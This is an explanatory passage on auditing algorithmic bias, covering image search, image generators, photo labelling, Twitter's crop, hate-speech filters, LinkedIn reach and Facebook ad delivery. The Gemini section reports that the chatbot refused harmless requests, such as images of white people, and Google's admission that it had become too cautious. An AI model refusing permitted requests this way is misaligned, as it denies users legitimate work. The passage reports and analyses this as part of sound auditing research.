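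Noble's screenshots prove that people could get these results, but not how often they did. They also don't show how much Google's ranking contributed and how much was due to the amount of pornography on the web. Her main complaint doesn't depend on either point. Like an offensive label on a photograph, such a result can do harm even if it is rare, and it is unsuitable for a child however much pornography the web contains. Her argument is weaker as an account of the cause, because she had no access to Google's system. She warned readers that her examples, from 2009 to 2015, would soon be out of date.

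### The world, the web or equal shares

Most portrayals are less extreme, so the verdict depends on the baseline. The CEO search shows how much. Suppose that women appeared in 15% of all the pictures of chief executives on the web. (The real share is unknown.)

| Baseline | Women | Shortfall in Google's results (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| The web as it is | 15% (invented) | 4 points |
| The world as it is | 27% | 16 points |
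| Equal shares | 50% | 39 points |

Who is responsible for the gap depends on the baseline. In this example, Google's ranking accounts for 4 of the 39 points. Another 12 come from the pictures that newspapers, companies and bloggers choose to publish, and the remaining 23 come from who gets to run companies.

The right way to measure how much a search engine adds to the skew is to compare its results with what is on the web, but researchers rarely have a fair sample of the web. Kay and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of Google's ranking from the effect of which pictures were available. Guilbeault and colleagues think the skew comes partly from what bloggers publish and what audiences prefer. Results that matched the web perfectly could still be harmful, because someone who looks up a job wants to know about the job, and the web may misrepresent it.

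The makeup of the workforce is the best baseline for deciding whether results mislead people, because a viewer's belief about it can be right or wrong. But the analyst must still choose a country and a year, and many searches have no such baseline. For example, Noble criticized the images Google returned for "beautiful" and "professor style", but there are no official statistics on beauty. Critics add that accurately showing an unequal workforce may discourage girls from entering it.

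Equal shares would avoid repeating past inequality but would give a false impression of the present. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results more highly when they matched the stereotype for the job, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to change. The researchers thought balanced results would not seem much worse if the pictures of the less common sex looked equally professional. For race, someone also has to decide which groups count and whether a group that makes up 2% of the population should appear as often as one that makes up 60%. Equal shares therefore work better as a goal that a company openly adopts than as a test of whether its results are accurate.

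### Image generators

Systems that create pictures from a written description raise the same dispute. Unlike search engines, they aren't limited to pictures that already exist, so they could draw a woman as easily as a man.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators overrepresented men in stereotypically male jobs by an average of 11.9 percentage points compared with US labour figures, but by only 8.5 points compared with global figures. Both comparisons used the same images, so more than a quarter of the exaggeration measured against US figures depended on the choice of labour figures. For stereotypically female jobs, the generators roughly matched the labour figures.

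*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used equal shares of women and men as its benchmark instead, with 50 images for each of 30 descriptions. It counts a result as biased if it has fewer than 18 women or fewer than 18 men. A model that matched the actual share of chief executives who were women, 27%, would produce about 14 women, and the result would count as biased. None of the four models came close to equal shares across all the descriptions. For example, "a chef" produced mostly men. Small changes in wording also affected the results.

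The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking of image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available generators, with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. It describes GPT-image-1's 35% male nurses as better than the 40% to 42% from three of the Stable Diffusion versions. That makes sense only if the goal is to match a mostly female profession, and the order would reverse if the goal were equal shares of men and women. With only 20 GPT-image-1 pictures of nurses, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so neither ranking is reliable. The overall difference is more convincing. Across five jobs, the Stable Diffusion models drew about 85% men and GPT-image-1 drew just under 70%.

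According to the review of earlier audits in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), image generators tend to draw too many white people as well as too many men. They also depict surgeons as white men far more often than the profession's real makeup would justify. The paper describes current fixes as only partly effective. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and others in which explicitly asking for pictures that go against a stereotype had limited effect.

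### Gemini's repair that ignored the question

Google tried to correct for such gaps in its chatbot Gemini, which began generating images of people in February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it seemed to refuse requests for images of white people. Google stopped it from generating people about three weeks after the launch. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images spread widely that week.

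Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had adjusted the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. He said the adjustment failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had separately become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He also said Google had not intended it to refuse to depict any group.

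The account is plausible, though he didn't say how the adjustment worked or what testing Google had done before the launch. The historical errors came from applying one baseline to every request. "A football player" leaves race open, so a company has to choose between showing races in equal shares and matching some real population. But "a white veterinarian" specifies race and "a German soldier in 1943" largely implies it, so varying race makes those pictures wrong. The failure is therefore weak evidence against showing a range of people when a request leaves race open.

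Guilbeault and his co-authors criticise companies for relying too heavily on simplistic filtering to remove bias, according to Stanford University (2025). Gemini's adjustment had a similar weakness because it treated different requests alike. It might have passed a test that used only open requests such as "a doctor". Adding historical scenes to the test would have exposed the wrong pictures, and comparing requests for "a Black teacher" and "a white teacher" could have revealed the refusals.

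## Testing photo labels, image crops and post moderation for unequal errors

Online platforms also use automated systems to label people's photos, crop them, and decide which posts to remove or promote. Each decision concerns a particular photo or post, so an analyst can often count the system's errors for each group. A few striking examples aren't enough to establish an error rate, though, and a system with a low average error rate can still make a grave error.

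### The label that Google Photos stopped using

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which recognises what is in people's pictures so that they can search for, say, cats. A couple of months later, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had put the label "gorillas" on pictures of himself and a Black friend. Racists have insulted Black people with such comparisons for centuries. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

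Two former Google employees blamed the training data, which included too few photos of Black people, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They also said that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch.

A photo-labeling app can mistake people for gorillas and still do well in an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose testers check 100,000 photos, of which 5,000 show Black people. The app gets 1% of those 5,000 wrong and 0.2% of the rest. It makes 240 errors, so it is 99.8% accurate, although its error rate is five times as high for photos of Black people. Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so mistaking a person for a gorilla lowers it no more than mistaking a cat for a dog.

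Google says nearly half a billion people search their photos in Google Photos each month. If one in a million of them saw a Black person labeled as an animal, that would be about 500 people. Testing can easily miss an error this rare. When testers find no errors in $n$ photos, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To rule out a rate above one in a million with that confidence, they would need to test about 3 million photos of Black people and find no such errors. It is more practical to look for the worst errors deliberately, for example by testing photos taken in poor light and checking for any animal label.

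In 2023 The New York Times tested photo apps with 44 images. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, and Apple's app also failed to find these primates. Google said the benefit of labelling these animals did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label, at least for a while, because people seldom need to search for gorillas.

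Blocking a word is justifiable as a stopgap, but it does not repair the classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. If the classifier still confuses some Black people with animals, the app may simply give them a different wrong label. Outsiders also cannot check whether the error persists, because the app never shows the blocked label. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, according to a person familiar with the incident, and Google fixed the problem before release.

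Google says it has since made its image collections more diverse. A convincing test would privately switch the label back on, run the classifier on a large, varied set of photos of Black people, and count how often it assigns any animal label. Google had published no such test by 2023. Google has since added search based on its Gemini models, so the newspaper's results may be out of date.

### Whom did Twitter's crop leave out?

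Twitter began using a model in 2018 to crop large pictures for its previews. In September 2020 Tony Arcieri, a programmer, posted tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other and a lot of white space between them. The preview always showed McConnell, whichever man was on top, as PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports. Other users then tried their own pairs.

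Arcieri's result looked stronger than it was because it was so consistent. The model scored every point in a picture and centred the crop on the highest-scoring one, so even a tiny difference between two faces decided the outcome the same way every time. Repeating the test a hundred times with the same photos of Obama and McConnell still gives evidence about only one pair of photos. People also tend to share surprising results. If 1,000 people each test one pair and the model picks the white face in 54% of them, 540 people have a surprising result to post, and the other 460 may not post theirs.

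Small tests of Twitter's image cropping were inconclusive. The researcher Vinay Prabhu posted 92 pairs of standardised faces, and the crop chose the Black face in 52, according to Gizmodo. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 67%, so the result is consistent with either no preference or a sizeable preference for Black faces. In January 2021, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner tested 30 pairs for *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*. The crop chose the lighter face in 14 pairs and the darker face in 14, and gave inconsistent results for the other two. They thought Twitter might have fixed the problem, but 30 pairs are far too few to tell.

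Twitter had also relied on too small a test before launching its image-cropping tool. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (Twitter, 2020) reports that the company used 200 image pairs for each comparison between groups and found no bias. If the tool actually favored one group in 54% of pairs, a test of that size had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

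The company then ran a much larger test, which *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes. The researchers collected photos of celebrities, drew one at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the model chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time, compared with 50% for an even choice.

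Yee and her co-authors report a one-point margin of error, but it covers only the random pairing of photos. They had just 213 photos of white women, so each appeared dozens of times, and a new set of photos could change the figures by more than a point.

The layout matters even more. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane copied the tall format of Arcieri's images and used standardised portraits, with 500 pairs for each comparison.

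| Comparison | Twitter's test, side by side | Prabhu and colleagues' test, tall format |
|---|---|---|
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women chosen over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

The gap in ordinary pictures was therefore smaller than the viral examples suggested, but in the kind of pictures people complained about, it was larger than the company's averages. Prabhu and colleagues warn that small changes to the shape, lighting or background changed the results so much that a tester could get almost any answer by choosing the layout.

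### Why the crop preferred some faces

Twitter had trained the model on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first, as a proxy for the most important part of a picture, but people may look first at whatever stands out. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model favoured high contrast, such as light skin against a dark background or dark eyes in a pale face, though they call this explanation speculative. When they scored each photo alone instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, which suggests that the surroundings mattered. They did not check whether the eye-tracking data were biased.

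Apple's cropping tool also predicts where people look, but it selected Black men over white men in 363 of Prabhu's 500 pairs. Predicting gaze therefore does not necessarily lead a cropping tool to favor white faces.

Users had also complained that the crop showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter's researchers found that only about 3% of pictures of either sex were cropped away from the head, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and his co-authors tested 336 full-length red-carpet photos of women, and 138 (41%) were cropped this way. Logos in the background drew the crop away from the face, though a woman whose picture was cropped to her chest would be just as embarrassed whatever the cause. The two figures can both be right, because the second comes from pictures chosen for a feature that causes the error.

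Twitter could have adjusted the model until its crops favored each group half the time. Yee and her co-authors argued against this because software would still be choosing whom to cut out of a picture without understanding what the picture meant. They compared several alternatives, including choosing among the high-scoring points at random, which would keep the crop from always favoring the same person but make previews unpredictable. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard shape in full, with an accurate preview before posting, so most photos were no longer cropped. Arcieri's very tall images were not a standard shape, and Twitter had said in 2020 that it might have to treat such pictures differently.

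### Hate-speech filters and African American English

A moderation system scores each post for offensiveness, and the platform acts on posts that score above a cut-off. Developers train the system on posts that people have rated. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed that this training can penalise African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. For example, Google's Perspective tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, a score of 95%.

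Sap and his co-authors trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%.

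A classifier can be accurate on tweets in a dialect and still wrongly flag many of the harmless ones if annotators rated most of the tweets in that dialect as offensive. Suppose they rated 940 of 1,000 tweets as offensive, and the classifier flags 97% of those and 28 of the other 60. It classifies about 944 of the 1,000 tweets correctly but flags nearly half of the harmless ones.

The error rates are also accurate only if the annotators' ratings are correct, and those ratings may be the source of the bias. To test this, Sap's team asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the text, some were told the likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 with the text alone and 0.44 with either kind of information. The annotators may have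 been trying not to seem prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white. But the experiment shows that the label depends on what annotators know about the speaker. If they often mistake friendly language for abuse, the true rate of false alarms is higher than 46.3%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found racial bias in classifiers trained on five different datasets. Sap's team did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so they did not test whether better-informed annotators would fix the bias. Xia et al. (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead trained a classifier to detect abuse while ignoring signs of the dialect, and reported substantially fewer false alarms.

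### Do language models moderate more fairly?

Platforms are now starting to use language models that take a written moderation policy as instructions. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same messages in African American English and in standard American English. Eighteen labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The test used only 20 pairs of messages, which Törnberg constructed by adding features of the dialect, so the gap may be larger or smaller for real posts.

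The harm done by a gap in toxicity scores depends on the cut-off for removing posts. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that an older classifier scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard English. If a message scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54 in African American English, a cut-off of 0.5 removes only the second version, and a cut-off of 0.6 removes neither.

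Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same word can be friendly or hateful. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing an anti-Black slur, an anti-gay slur or an insult for women. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed. The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the anti-Black slur, nearly every system did worse than chance.

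The comparison somewhat favors the annotators, who were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community. The models' basic instructions didn't include this context. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots. Most of the systems are also well behind current models. Still, the same difficulty arises in practice, because moderators often have to judge a post without knowing who wrote it.

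Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use to the instructions, which helped some systems and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, but mainly because it rated both kinds of post as less likely to break the rules, by an average of 13 points for reclaimed uses and 6 for hateful ones. A platform that made this change would wrongly remove fewer posts but miss more abuse.

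*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a Chinese language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the group, the gap fell to 3.6 points, so much of the original gap came from differences in the test sentences. But even with the same wording, the models still missed more hate speech against some groups than others. A platform that measures only wrongful removals would overlook this problem.

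### Changing "female" to "male" on LinkedIn

In November 2025 many women on LinkedIn reported that more people saw their posts after they changed their stated sex to male. Megan Cornish, a mental health professional whose reach had been falling for months, said her impressions (the number of times her posts were displayed) quadrupled within a week. She had also used a chatbot to rewrite her profile and posts in a more "male coded" style, according to GlobeSt's *Women Rethink How to Be Seen on LinkedIn* (2026). Simone Bonnett, a consultant, reported a 1,300% increase in impressions after she changed her pronouns and called herself Simon E, according to Briefly's *Bro boost*.

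According to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, LinkedIn replied that its systems use hundreds of signals to decide how visible a post is, but not age, race or gender. As with the Apple Card, this doesn't settle the complaint, because the systems may still use proxies for sex. If they favour a style or subject more common among men, rewriting a post could increase its reach even though the gender setting has no effect.

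The women's tests can't separate these explanations, because many of the women changed several things at once. According to SpaceDaily, a reporter for the news agency AFP also saw her reach rise after changing her settings to male, but she compared her posts with those of the week before. Different posts attract different numbers of readers. A post about pretending to be a man was also likely to do well while the subject was popular, and someone who starts a test after a few bad months may see her reach recover whatever she changes. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) describes months of complaints from heavy users about falling reach, so changes to the system itself could also have affected the results.

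The reports are also likely to be one-sided, as with the Twitter crop. If one account in 20 doubles its reach in a typical week by chance, about 50 of every 1,000 women who change the setting will have a doubling to report, even if the change has no effect.

A better test would recruit several hundred women and randomly choose half to change only their gender setting. All of them would keep posting as usual, without mentioning the experiment. The organisers would decide in advance how to measure reach, and would publish every result. If an account's reach typically doubles or halves from one period to the next, they would need about 230 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% effect. Further groups could change only their name or only their writing style. A change of name might increase reach because readers prefer posts by men, even if LinkedIn's software treats everyone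 alike.

LinkedIn could more easily test whether an author's stated sex affects ranking by having its system rank the same post twice, changing only that setting. To look for proxies for sex, it would also have to compare the overall reach of men's and women's posts and find out which signals produce any difference.

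## Finding out who is shown adverts for jobs, housing and credit

The women who tested LinkedIn could see how many people their posts reached, but someone who is never shown a job advert has nothing to compare and so no reason to complain. Evidence of unfairness in advert delivery (how a platform decides who sees each advert) therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### From the advertiser's request to the final audience

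*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes how an advert reaches people on Facebook. Each step can create a gap between groups in who sees the advert.

1. The advertiser writes the advert, chooses an audience and says how much it will pay. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica managed to buy housing adverts that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later agreed to stop advertisers from choosing audiences by age, sex or postcode for housing, jobs and credit.
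2. Whenever someone in that audience opens Facebook, the advert enters an auction against every other advert aimed at that person. If other advertisers want women more than men, women cost more to reach.
3. Facebook doesn't simply take the highest bid. It also predicts how likely people are to respond to the advert and how much it will interest this particular person, so a cheaper advert can win.
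4. The winner appears on the screen, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. People who use the site more have more chances to see the advert.

Price alone can skew an advert's audience. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each open the site once, and an employer bids 10 cents to show each of them a job advert. A clothes shop bids 12 cents for 600 of the women and 300 of the men, because those people often buy clothes. The employer loses those 900 auctions and wins the rest, so 400 women and 700 men see the job advert. The audience is 64% men, although the employer asked for everyone and nobody predicted who would want the job. A bid of 13 cents would have reached all 2,000 people.

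Predictions can have an even larger effect. Suppose the employer pays only for clicks, at $1 each, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advert to a man is then worth 2 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If a rival advert is worth 1.5 cents whoever sees it, the job advert wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. In practice, rivals' bids vary, so the result would be less extreme, but an auction can turn a moderate difference in predicted interest into a much larger difference in who sees the advert.

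### High-pay adverts for simulated men

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested whether a person's stated sex changes the adverts that Google shows. Their software ran 1,000 browsers as simulated users. It set a random half to female and the rest to male on the page where Google lets users edit their advertising profile. Every browser then visited 100 popular employment sites and collected adverts from the Times of India website.

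The researchers trained a classifier on 900 browsers to guess each one's sex from its adverts, rather than deciding in advance which adverts to count. To guard against mistaking a chance pattern for a real one, they tested it on the other 100 browsers, where it was right 93% of the time. The adverts that best identified the male browsers were for a coaching service for jobs paying "$200k+", and appeared 1,852 times for the male browsers and 318 times for the female ones.

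The setting very likely caused this difference, since the browsers were otherwise alike. But the finding depends heavily on one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the test two months later, the same company's adverts appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to browsers set to male, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant in that test or in three other versions of the experiment.

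Datta and colleagues also couldn't tell who was responsible for the gap. The coaching company might have asked for its adverts to be shown to men, or Google's system might have learned that men were more likely to click. Google's policies allowed it to choose adverts by sex, so the gap could have arisen without a mistake or a breach of its rules.

### When women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for the cause of gaps in who sees adverts. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which ran the same Facebook advert in 191 countries and targeted both men and women aged 18 or over. Men saw the advert 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, so men had 28% more views. Among people aged 35 to 44, men had 45% more views than women.

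Women clicked on the advert in 0.167% of views, compared with 0.131% for men, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap in how many men and women it reached. Women were also more active on Facebook, which gave the platform plenty of chances to show them the advert. The gap had no clear link to women's education or their share of the workforce in each country, which counts against the idea that the system had learned local prejudices.

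The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and the difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. The careers website had set the same maximum bid for both sexes, usually 20 cents per click. At that price and those click rates, 1,000 views by women were worth about 33 cents and 1,000 views by men about 26 cents. If Facebook predicted the clicks correctly, the advert should have had an advantage of about 27% in auctions for women compared with auctions for men. Competition from other advertisers must have more than cancelled that advantage.

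Shops have a reason to pay more to show adverts to women. Lambrecht and Tucker found, in data from an online retailer, that women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men who did so to put something in their basket. A retailer that bids more to reach women can make a science advert less visible to them, even if it has no opinion about women in science.

The price explanation is convincing but unproven, because the researchers could not see the auctions. Facebook's suggested bids are advice to advertisers, not the winning prices. The website paid about 12 cents per click for both men and women. This doesn't rule out the price explanation, because an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid loses the more expensive auctions and is billed only for those it wins.

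The size of the gap again depends on the measure. Women clicked almost as many times as men in total (3,507 against 3,570), even though they saw the advert less often. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether Facebook was trying to even out the clicks, but found no sign of this because clicks varied widely between age groups.

Smaller tests on Google, Instagram and Twitter in the United States also reached more men. The gap was largest on Instagram, where men viewed the advert 9,595 times and women 1,560 times. Instagram was the only platform where men who saw the advert were more likely than women to click on it, so price and predicted response may both have directed the advert towards men there.

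### When the advert's content changes the audience

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The researchers then changed the adverts' content while keeping the budget and requested audience fixed, and ran the adverts at the same time so that they faced the same competition.

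The audience for a bodybuilding advert was more than 75% men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics advert was more than 90% women. The picture had by far the largest effect on who saw an advert. When the researchers swapped the pictures on two adverts while they were running, the mix of men and women roughly reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

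To find out whether viewers or software caused the difference, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but the file still contained the image. In a test aimed at all American adults, the hidden pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% male, and those chosen to appeal to women reached one that was about 45% male. Viewers could not have caused this difference, so Facebook's software had very likely classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

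Measuring race was harder because Facebook reports an audience's sex and location but not its race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, in which people state their race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so the location of each view indicated the viewer's likely race. About 10% of the adverts went to people outside those regions, whose race the researchers could not infer.

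The researchers then advertised 11 types of job, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies. For housing, they ran each advert twice, swapping which regions supplied the white and Black voters, so that local tastes would not look like a racial difference. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy.

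The comparison between adverts makes this strong evidence. Higher Facebook use among the Black voters on the list could explain an audience that is 60% Black, but not why two adverts sent to the same list at the same time reach different people. The experiment shows less about the job market as a whole, because it used the researchers' own adverts and instructed Facebook to seek clicks. Facebook may deliver employers' real adverts differently. The experiment also doesn't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong, since men may well be more likely to click on an advert for lumberjacks.

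### Meta's repair

Facebook had argued in one lawsuit that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company said the department had no evidence that its advert delivery system contributed to discrimination. The experiments make both positions hard to defend. They also show why limiting advertisers' choice of audience was not enough. In the budget and hidden-picture tests, the skew was stronger when the researchers targeted all American adults than when they targeted a smaller list, perhaps because the system had more people to choose from.

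The Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the people who see a housing advert resemble those eligible to see it.

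The system checks the audience while the advert is running. If men make up a larger share of the audience than of the eligible people, it changes the bids to slow delivery to men, speed up delivery to women, or both, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). It does not directly use each person's sex or race to choose a bid, but according to the paper, the effect is the same if the system works.

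Meta began using its Variance Reduction System for American housing adverts in early 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), and voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts. The extension matters more for credit now that the federal regulator has dropped disparate impact from its lending rule.

The settlement sets two measures of success, variance and coverage. Variance is the difference between the makeup of an advert's eligible audience and the makeup of its views, by sex or race. If women make up 50% of eligible people but account for 42% of views, the variance for sex is 8%. For race, variance is the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. Coverage is the percentage of adverts whose variance is below a set limit.

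Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks the figures. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for housing adverts with at least 300 views from May to August 2024.

| Adverts within the limit | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
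| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, but the targets for race were modest. After the repair, 36% of adverts still had a racial variance above 5%, and 16% had a variance above 10%.

The figures for race are also less certain, because Meta estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Using simulated data, Guidehouse found that the results depended on the minimum probability Meta required before assigning someone to a racial group. It considered Meta's minimum of 50% reasonable. But wrong guesses about race can make a gap look smaller than it is, as wrong guesses about sex can.

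### What the targets leave out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the settlement and Meta's system reduce discrimination. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) summarises that analysis for lawyers and concludes that the system falls short.

One problem is that the targets are based on the number of views rather than the number of people who see an advert. If 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. This is a realistic worry, because Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who saw the science advert tended to see it more often than men did. Equal numbers of views would therefore have reached fewer women than men.

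Meta could also meet the targets by "levelling down", which the settlement does not forbid. Suppose the eligible audience for a flat advert is half women, but men see it 700 times and women see it 300 times. Cutting the men's views to 300 would remove the variance without helping any women find a flat.

Coverage counts every advert equally, however many views it gets. If 19 adverts with 2,000 views each meet the limit and one with a million views does not, coverage is 95%, although fewer than 4% of all views came from adverts that met it. This example is hypothetical, but the rules would permit it. In Guidehouse's figures, adverts with more than 1,000 views did slightly better than the wider group, which is mildly reassuring. But 1,000 views is a small campaign, so the very largest adverts could do much worse.

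Ebadolahi adds that the system raises advertisers' costs, ignores combinations of traits, such as being both Black and a woman, and applies only when the advertiser labels an advert as being for housing, a job or credit. Meta also provides too little data for outsiders to audit the system fully. The system compares the views with the audience the advertiser chose, so if that audience already contains few Black people, the imbalance will remain even with a perfect score.

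Meta was still using the system in June 2025, according to Ebadolahi. When the parties agreed the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page was last revised in January 2025 and lists compliance reports only up to a December 2024 update. It therefore doesn't cover the last 18 months of oversight or show whether Meta kept the system running afterwards.

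### Job adverts in Europe

The American settlement did not cover Europe, where campaigners took complaints about job adverts to equality bodies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex when showing job adverts to Facebook users. The women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann pursued the case, and Berty Bannor, a lawyer there, described it in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

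Bannor said the case drew on research by the campaign group Global Witness, which took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed them selectively to men or women. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the adverts had pictures and text tailored to each job, which might have explained the different audiences. If neutral adverts also reach different audiences, the type of job itself probably influences delivery.

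France's rights defender, a public equality body, also issued a decision on Meta's job adverts in 2025. In the United States, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, has sued Meta over how it delivers adverts. These cases test whether a platform is responsible for a skew in who sees an advert when the advertiser never requested it.

### A service to users or a hidden exclusion?

Facebook has said, "we try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them." This can be useful. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of albums, the audience reached was 80% white for the country music list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. If those audiences matched people's tastes, the system saved many people from adverts they didn't want, and nobody lost much by missing a list of albums.

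Showing an advert equally to different groups can also cost the advertiser money. Suppose 3% of men and 1% of women would click on a job advert, and an employer can afford 1,000 views. Showing it only to men brings 30 clicks. Splitting the views equally brings 20, 15 from men and 5 from women, so each click costs 50% more. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of a live campaign offering help to small business owners, argues that equal delivery reduces performance whenever groups respond at different rates, even if the platform predicts those responses perfectly.

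But that calculation leaves out the women who wanted the job. In the example, 10 in every 1,000 women would have clicked, and none of them saw the advert. An average about women is a poor reason to hide a vacancy from a woman who is looking for that kind of work. She also can't easily find out that it was hidden, because she can't open another person's Facebook feed the way she could buy a magazine aimed at somebody else. And a click is only a proxy for an applicant's suitability, which is what an employer cares about.

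The defence is even weaker when price causes the skew. Women were more likely than men to click on the science advert, so showing it to them less often did not serve them by Facebook's own standard. They saw it less often mainly because other companies would pay more to reach them.

Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the delivery system's code might not reveal this problem, because a regulator would find only an instruction to keep costs down. They also tried to fix the problem by running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more to reach the women. Facebook rejected the adverts because its anti-discrimination rules did not allow job adverts to exclude either sex.

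Switching off Facebook's predictions would not fully solve the problem, because differences in advert prices would remain. Ali and colleagues suggest several other options, including a separate section where users can search for jobs and housing. That would help people who are already looking, but not a woman who had never considered a career in science. Lambrecht and Tucker propose an option that may be more useful to her. The platform could let advertisers ask for equal delivery to men and women, and pay whatever that costs.

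## Checking what a risk score predicts: Black patients passed over for extra care

A large American hospital used a score that predicted medical costs to help decide who got extra care, which led it to overlook many seriously ill Black patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could trace the cause more exactly than outside auditors can, because they had the score's inputs and outputs and the patients' later health records.

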